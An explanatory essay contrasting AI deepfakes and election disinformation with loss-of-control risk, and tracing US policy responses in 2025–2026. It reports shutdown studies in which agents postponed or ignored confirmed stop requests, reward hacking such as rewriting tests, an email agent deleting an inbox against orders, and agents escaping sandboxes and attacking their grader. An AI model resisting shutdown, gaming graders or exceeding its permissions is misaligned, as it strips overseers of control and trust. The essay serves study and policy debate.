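# AI's near-term harms to the information environment and long-term loss of control: why countries weigh them differently

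## The two concerns and the vocabulary for comparing them

Governments, researchers and companies disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve attention first. One concern is harm to the information environment, meaning the news, platforms, search tools and conversations through which people learn what is happening and form opinions. AI already makes false recordings and fake news bulletins cheap to produce, and many people worry about the effect on elections and political stability. The other concern is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. People at American AI companies press this concern hardest, and many of them treat it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

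Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied it, but the clip went viral during the legal "silence period", when Slovak media may not discuss election developments (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024, *Beyond the deepfake hype*). Šimečka had led in the polls but lost the election.

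Three years later, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, stop when an operator tells them to. In one trial, the model Kimi K3 ran a check that confirmed the stop request was genuine, then returned the code for postponing shutdown, with the explanation that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

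The Slovak clip could do damage only through what voters believed, while the Kimi K3 case didn't depend on anyone believing anything false, only on whether the program stopped.

### From cheap fakes to contested elections

The harm to the information environment begins with a change in costs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, uses the term "epistemic flood" for when producing plausible content costs far less than checking and correcting it. Its opening example is a deepfake, a realistic audio recording, image or video of a person or event that is made or altered with AI. In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, automated phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in the state and urged them to save their vote for November. A forged caller ID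 pointed to a local political official. Deceptive phone calls are not new, but AI made this one cheaper to produce, while finding the culprit and reaching the same voters with a correction still cost about as much as before.

Personalisation comes next. A robocall gives everyone the same message, whereas a chatbot can fit its arguments to one listener. Deceit is optional here. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe assistants that flatter their users and so harden the views those users already hold, in private exchanges that no opponent gets to answer. (How far such conversations shift political opinion is a question for experiments.)

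The material then has to reach an audience. Automated accounts, run by software instead of a person, can post it repeatedly around the clock, and Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* notes that generative AI helps state-linked groups produce bilingual content in bulk, tailored to local politics. The material also spreads through ordinary channels. In Slovakia, prominent politicians shared the fake clip themselves. In Ireland, in October 2025, a Facebook account named "RTÉ News AI" posted an imitation of the national broadcaster's bulletin. RTÉ reported that the video announced that the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and that Friday's election was cancelled. The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and was shared nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), and Meta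 removed the account only after a newspaper contacted the company.

The most direct damage is a false belief, as when a Connolly supporter thinks the election is off and stays at home. The video is disinformation, which is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is any false content, whatever the intent, so it also covers the video when a supporter shares it in good faith.

Convincing fakes also do slower damage by making people doubt real evidence. Once people know such fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it AI-made and hope to get away with it, even if nobody has faked the event in question. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. De Nadal and Jančárik describe the reverse, in which politicians present a deepfake as real and claim to believe it. Bangladesh's election of February 2026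 shows how a public might get used to doubting even real photographs. Days after a gunman shot the activist Osman Hadi in Dhaka, while the country was arguing about who had ordered the attack, a photograph circulated of the alleged shooter sitting with a man named Kayem. The fact-checkers at FactWatch found that it was AI-made, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026).

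The chain ends with a contested election result. Graphika reports that false narratives, which usually attack candidates, increasingly also attack the electoral process and its institutions. A losing side that can point to fakes, or plausibly allege them, has a ready reason to reject the count.

The early links in this chain are documented, but the evidence that exposure changes election outcomes is weak. De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that the clip decided the Slovak election. Supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, tended to distrust pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. Pro-Kremlin outlets had also been trying to influence Slovak opinion for more than a decade. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation. A public that believes such stories will readily believe a fake about fraud, but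 it hardly needs one to distrust elections. In Ireland, Connolly won by a landslide, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors elections. Neither case shows that a deepfake changed the result. Damage to trust is harder to rule out because vote counts don't measure it.

This can happen without a defective AI system. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public consultation with strict identity checks, in which every submission comes from a real citizen and most were written with AI's help. Officials used to treat length and polish as rough signs of effort and conviction. Those signs now mean little, so the officials misjudge what the public wants, even though every letter is honest and every chatbot has followed its rules.

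### From the wrong reward to a system nobody can stop

The usual argument that AI poses a risk of loss of control starts from a defect called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding results they can measure. Suppose they reward a programming agent when its code passes a set of tests. An agent that rewrites the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the code, and training strengthens whichever behaviour earned the reward.

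Even a well-chosen reward can go wrong. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) uses persistence as an example. Developers want an agent that keeps going after setbacks, because one that gives up at the first is useless for a long project. But an agent that is persistent enough will also resist correction, because an order to stop is another obstacle to finishing the task. The paper draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a possible remedy, which is to make the system uncertain whether it has the right goal. It then has less reason to resist, since the person correcting it may know better.

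The next link is what people connect a program to, since a misaligned program with no access to anything is harmless. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to the danger. It concentrates on outside factors, beginning with a system's intended use and the environment in which it runs. A small accident shows why these factors matter. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tried out an email agent for weeks on a test inbox. When Yue used it on the real inbox, it lost the original instruction and deleted everything, despite orders to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. A lost instruction and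 full access to the mailbox were enough to cause the accident, and nothing in the story suggests that the agent was trying to resist anyone.

Yue could still reach the machine, but the last link in the chain is a system that people cannot switch off. Philosophers and computer scientists study this as the "shutdown problem". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out two versions. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called for "corrigible" agents, which accept shutdown, do not deceive their operators, and preserve and repair safety measures. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires only that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The paper relaxes these conditions further by requiring the right behaviour only in specified circumstances and allowing an agent to encourage its own shutdown if carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

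Breaking Thornley's first condition is much less serious than breaking the second. If an agent ignores a stop message, somebody can still cut the power, but if it disables the switch or copies itself somewhere else beforehand, perhaps nobody can shut it down.

Biyani and colleagues measured the lesser failure by inserting a stop request at one of ten points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks. They gave the model a tool for checking that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the share of responses that did not comply was 0.8% and 3.6% on two standard sets of tasks and 1.4% on sessions from real developers. The highest rate for any one model across a whole set of tasks was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Rates were higher for some kinds of request. On the developer sessions, Qwen did not comply with 18.2% of the plainest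 requests, which told it to stop now. Across all models on those sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request, so confusion about who was asking cannot explain them. About a quarter of the non-compliant responses on those sessions said the task came first, but Biyani and colleagues do not take such statements as proof of the underlying cause.

In earlier runs without the checking tool, Qwen's non-compliance rate on the harder task set was 47.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23.0%, compared with zero when it had the tool. Some of this non-compliance looks like sensible suspicion, since any stranger can halt an agent that obeys every stop message. When the experimenters planted bogus stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 and Fable 5 on only one.

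These experiments provide little evidence about the final steps in the chain. In the two standard task sets, the models responded to recorded histories and executed no commands, and no setting tested whether a model could stop a determined operator from shutting it down. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert assessment for governments, treats loss of control as a hypothesis. ASIS International's summary defines it as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, with control costly or even impossible to regain. According to Computer Weekly's account of the report, AI systems could not yet cause this, and the evidence was insufficient to say when or how they might.

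More of the early links appeared in the following months. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. By September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had got out of their "sandboxes", the sealed software environments meant to contain them. Techdirt also objected that the word "rogue" humanises the agents, and that it makes good headlines but hides the important issues. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument for loss of control, which requires only that a system pursues the wrong thing and people fail to stop it, whether or not anything like rebellion goes on inside it.

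### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Writers have usually classed information harm as "near-term" and loss of control as "long-term". The labels come from a dispute among researchers. Baum (2016) reported that talk of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was irritating people in the field, including some who complained that it distracted from real problems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities, one working on challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain risks such as broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it a mistake to see the two as disconnected, because policies and collaborations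 set up now could shape the long run, and those working on present problems could use the other side's forecasting.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They collected published definitions and found that these mixed several distinctions, sometimes within one definition. One guide defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI would have to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree: impacts (when the harm comes), certainty (how certain it is), extremity (how severe it could be) and capabilities (how capable the AI must be to cause it).

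Confusing a risk's severity with its timing has led people to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which few experts expected such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to answer a question about severity. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of the worry to overpopulation on Mars raises a third question, whether anyone can do useful work on a problem so far from present experience.

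Three examples come out differently on the four questions:

| Risk | When? | How certain? | How severe? | How capable must the AI be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake recording just before a vote | Now | Several cases on record; effect on results in dispute | One election, perhaps a contested result | Today's cheap tools are enough |
| Lasting public doubt about all recorded evidence | Builds over years, could last for decades | Plausible mechanism, hard to measure | Broad: courts, journalism and elections all rely on recordings | Today's cheap tools are enough |
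| Loss of control over AI agents | In dispute: within years, much later or never | Early links seen in tests and accidents, the last one speculative | Up to human extinction | Beyond the systems of early 2026, in the International AI Safety Report's judgement |

The old labels fit the middle row poorly because the harm it describes needs only current technology, but its worst effects could arrive late and last. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that research would neglect this combination, and they placed most of their own work there.

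In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas examined what they called an alleged gulf between the camps. They proposed borrowing from law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on their reasons for it. The dispute continued, and became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter raised concerns about both machines flooding information channels with propaganda and humanity losing control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked what companies were already doing. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence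 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention propaganda. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

By then politicians had joined the debate. Ashby's *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* lists Britain's prime minister Rishi Sunak with Elon Musk and Bostrom among those warning of catastrophe. It puts researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble on the other side, and notes that the American vice president Kamala Harris had also urged attention to near-term risks. Ashby's near-term risks include deepfakes, while the examples Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh gave in 2019 were privacy and bias, so concern about the information environment seems to have become prominent in the "near-term" camp fairly late.

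The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have since become much less useful. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes humans beginning to lose control of the most capable AI systems within about three years. Someone who finds that plausible regards loss of control as a near-term risk. Many researchers find it implausible. The two sides disagree about how certain the danger is and how fast capabilities will grow, and calling the danger "long-term" assumes an answer to both questions.

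### Salience, and four ways to measure it

Salience is how prominent a risk is in the minds of a public or government, which is separate from how large the risk is. Four measures of salience are commonly used: public opinion, captured by surveys; media attention, captured by counts of news stories; official statements, made in speeches, hearings and strategy papers; and binding law, meaning duties that a court or regulator can enforce. These measures can give conflicting results within one country.

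Ireland's response to the fake bulletin illustrates this. The national broadcaster and the leading newspapers covered the video at once. The following month Art O'Leary, the head of the Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that dealing with deepfakes resembled a game of "whack-a-mole", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Judged by its media coverage and official statements, Ireland looks alarmed. National law was further behind. The Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025) quotes a lawyer who called a pending bill on voice and image "a step in that direction" and was unsure that it would gain traction. Turnout rose by 1.9 percentage points on the previous presidential election, to 45.8%, but only a survey of public opinion could show whether voters were worried.

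The term "loss of control" appears in a similar range of documents. Apollo Research points out that it is used in California's Senate Bill 53, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and some companies' own safety policies. A simple count of mentions would miss how much these differ in binding force: the California text is law, the federal text was a proposal, companies choose whether to sign the European code, and a company can rewrite its own policy.

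A law can mislead about a state's motives, even though it is the hardest of the four signals to send and so may seem the most reliable. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that governments may use rules against misinformation to police political debate, and note that several have made fake news a crime, with penalties ranging from fines to imprisonment. A strict law against false content may therefore reflect a state's wish for content control, meaning rules on what people may publish and what AI systems may say, more than public fear of AI.

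## The United States: company warnings about loss of control and the federal response

In autumn 2026 the heads of America's leading AI companies asked for limits on their products, which most industries resist. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this as an admission that the companies trusted neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. The federal government responded with a voluntary agreement. A year earlier it had asked its standards agency to stop listing misinformation among AI's risks. Federal AI policy thus had few binding requirements on either loss of control or misinformation, though for quite different reasons.

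### Why people inside the companies worry

Concern about losing control of AI predates the companies' products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls getting involved in research on AI's risks in 2016 and wondering whether to work in the field at all. At that time, the subject was mainly of interest to a small circle of computer scientists, philosophers and donors. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Parts of the movement give great weight to humanity's survival over the very long run. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider audience. In 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI safely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company,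 which has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading developers, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

People who thought AI might escape human control went to work at the companies building it, partly hoping to steer its development. Alarm among the staff therefore partly reflects who applied for the jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about this danger since long before chatbots. He knows things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but he held strong views before those systems existed.

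This background probably also shapes which risks the companies leave out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption among the serious risks of AI. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it omits false news and damage to elections.

History cannot explain why the warnings grew so much louder in 2026, which Amodei attributes to two recent developments. One is that AI now helps to build AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observes that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading companies. He argues that this has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. Faster progress matters for control because each new model may arrive before people have finished examining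 the last one.

The other development is a series of incidents in which agents left their test environments. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and that both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Anthropic eventually disclosed four such cases and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The incident that troubled Amodei most involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work.

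Nobody was hurt, and Amodei grants that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is extrapolating from the observed misalignment to more capable agents, and whether this happens depends on how quickly defenders improve with the same tools. The harm he describes is economic and falls short of human extinction.

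### From a resignation to a call for legislation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

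Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not make that decision alone. In an interview reported by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he expected the race to force it to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is better evidence of the mood among researchers than of the company's record.

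Hubinger replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He wrote that people at Anthropic really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Nobody can check that figure against a record of past extinctions, and it has no stated upper limit, so it shows only how worried a well-informed person is. His other admission concerns a large part of his own job and is easier to assess. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

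Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of Saturday, September 12. He asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, without halting training, so that work on safety could keep up. The plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their premises and systems, much as an employee would have. The evaluators check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once.
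2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

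Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a national security risk of their own. How much his proposal lets companies slow down therefore depends on how large that lead is estimated to be, and people who think it is small can accept all of his premises and still oppose slowing down.

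According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, support came within nine hours. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but stayed out of more recent appeals from the industry, posted that "Dario is right". Altman agreed around midday. In the evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz sensibly doubted that the four men meant the same thing by "slow". An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the House was going to vote that week on who pays for electricity infrastructure.

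Opposition came from two sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in two television interviews that Sunday and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, thought pacing was far too weak. Later in September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* attacks the bill from a free-market position as a plan for comprehensive government control over advanced computing.

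The companies tried again on November 30. Amodei now proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases, VandeHei and Allen report. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, which goes further than the usual case, in which the danger starts from a defect. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given a warning of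 his own in lectures in Toronto that month.)

In his essay, Amodei again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes companies can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei asserts that all will go well if everyone does their job but hardly argues for it. The complaint is fair, since Hubinger's admission in September that no plan existed is difficult to square with the essay's confidence. In the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

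### The charge of self-interest

Sceptics have long suspected that warnings of catastrophe are a kind of advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Quartz read one of Amodei's earlier essays as a "positioning statement" as well as an assessment of a threat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but objects to Amodei's part in setting the pace. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion, so a slowdown then might have suited it well.

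Sacks's charge is "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Replying to Amodei's November proposals, he argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that the many firms adapting small models for their own use cannot. Advocates of AI safety answer that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Berkowitz suggests another motive. With midterm elections 51 days away and some legislators begging for action, public restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

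These explanations fit the chief executives better than Coxon. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. He did keep his equity in OpenAI, but a post accusing OpenAI of gambling with human lives is unlikely to have been meant to promote the company. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing the safety work still to be done.

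According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and in the same document set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show whether Anthropic sincerely fears these risks or is using them to promote itself.

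Sacks's dare in September suggested judging the companies by whether they would slow down voluntarily, which is a fair test. Anthropic has slowed down slightly. It brought in outside evaluators, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a waiting period before a new model may help improve its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this period is 14 days, well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. The shortfall is equally consistent with a fear of losing ground by waiting alone and with a preference for talking about restraint over practising it. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so the measures did not seem to frighten investors.

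Amodei could be right about the danger from AI agents even if Sacks is right that Amodei's rules would favour large companies. Suspicion that the companies are acting out of self-interest is a good reason to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting them.

### What studies of current models support

One such question is what training teaches a model to pursue. A model that tries to help its users and a model that tries to score well behave identically as long as helpful work earns the best score, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the difference in versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing while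 its users or developers favoured another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

This supports an early step in the argument for loss of control, that rewards can lead to misalignment. The result comes from one run of one model, with beliefs planted by the researchers and without the safety training a product would get, so it cannot be used to estimate how often released models do this. Siding with a grader is also very different from resisting shutdown. But the finding is a problem for safety testing, because a test is a kind of grader. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may do well on safety tests for that reason alone, and good results would then reveal little about its behaviour when nobody is scoring it. Coxon's remark to Mills that models "know when they're being tested" points to the same difficulty,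 though it is an observation from daily work and not a measurement.

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates the most capable general-purpose AI systems, reviewed the argument and the evidence, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agrees, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

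METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed, and the withheld examples suggested that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had indicated. METR depends on companies for access and might be lenient with them as a result, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement.

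Both sides can use METR's verdict. Sceptics can cite it to argue that no model in mid-2026 was about to escape permanently. Amodei's case for pacing, however, does not require a high current risk. If the models are safe because their capability is limited, that assurance lasts only until capability grows, and he thinks it is growing faster than before. Neither the Apollo and OpenAI study nor METR's review supports a figure such as Hubinger's 10%, but they make it hard to dismiss the worry about loss of control as marketing.

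### How misinformation left federal AI policy

The Trump administration had by then removed misinformation from its account of AI's risks. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its section on protecting free speech and American values recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revise its AI Risk Management Framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. A companion document on generative AI, which NIST published in 2024 under President Biden, listed "information integrity" as one of twelve risks and included deliberate disinformation in it.

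The recommendation matters because many organisations use NIST's lists to decide what to test for, and they can more easily skip a risk that is no longer listed. It did not repeal any law, since the framework had never been one.

Many American conservatives think officials use the word "misinformation" to justify censorship. Their evidence comes mostly from the pandemic and the 2020 election, when federal officials urged social media companies to take down posts. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Disinformation Governance Board, then dissolved it within months after an outcry. Two states and several individuals sued over the pressure on platforms. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. In an order he signed on the first day of his second term,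 Trump declared that the previous administration had infringed protected speech under the guise of fighting misinformation.

Constitutional law reinforces this view. The First Amendment has no general exception for falsehood, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Fraud, defamation and perjury are punishable because they cause particular harms. When a federal agency classifies "misinformation" as a risk, critics see a first step toward punishing it, although the classification itself punishes no one.

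The administration is also concerned about the information environment, but it sees the danger as political bias and censorship rather than false content. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed another order, on "woke AI", which restricted federal purchases of language models to those that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The plan also proposes that the government examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

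Concern about loss of control received more support in the same document. The plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it recommends federal research on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and AI control. In the summer of 2025, the White House wanted to remove information harms from its risk framework and was willing to fund research on loss of control, but it did not want to regulate companies over either concern.

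### President Trump and the White House Accord

Trump initially rejected the warnings of September 2026. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Fifteen days later he met at the White House with the people who had voiced those fears. He and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee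 receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems in them.

The clause on hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. Alignment is also mentioned by name, only two weeks after the president dismissed the larger fear. None of the four layers, as Mascellino reports them, deals with deepfakes, false news or elections.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does leave open the possibility that laws might eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.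 It includes the outside evaluators from Amodei's own plan but not the limit on the pace of development. In early December, Reuters reported, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, a deadline that also depends on the companies' consent.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump also ordered federal agencies, on the day of the signing, to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The bill from Sanders and Casar uses nearly the same word in the researchers' much narrower sense. American documents from this period may therefore use the term with either meaning.

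In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Between September and November, he had gone from denying the danger to accepting some precautions, but his position on binding rules had changed much less. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Competition with China is a theme of all these statements, and it may explain his position better than any view about how likely loss of control is.

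Congress was more eager to legislate on AI than the president was. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that the industry's leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. After the midterms, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for strict regulation among members of the new Congress but expected that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. By the end of 2026, loss of control was a very salient risk in official statements in the United States, but federal statutes barely addressed it.

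### Deepfake laws in Congress and the states

Many American laws on deepfakes are state laws, so federal AI policy is a poor guide to how the country regulates them. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California passed its own law the same year, and Minnesota followed in 2023. By 2025, more than two dozen states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, had rules on election deepfakes. Most require a label on AI-made political material, but a few, including Texas and Minnesota, ban certain deepfakes in the weeks before a vote.

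Courts have limited how far states can regulate deceptive election content. In 2024 California banned a broad range of it and, in a separate law, required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the ban within weeks and struck down both laws in August 2025. The judge ruled that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform requirement conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Narrow laws that only require a label have a better chance of surviving in court, but someone who fakes a candidate's voice to deceive voters is unlikely to label it.

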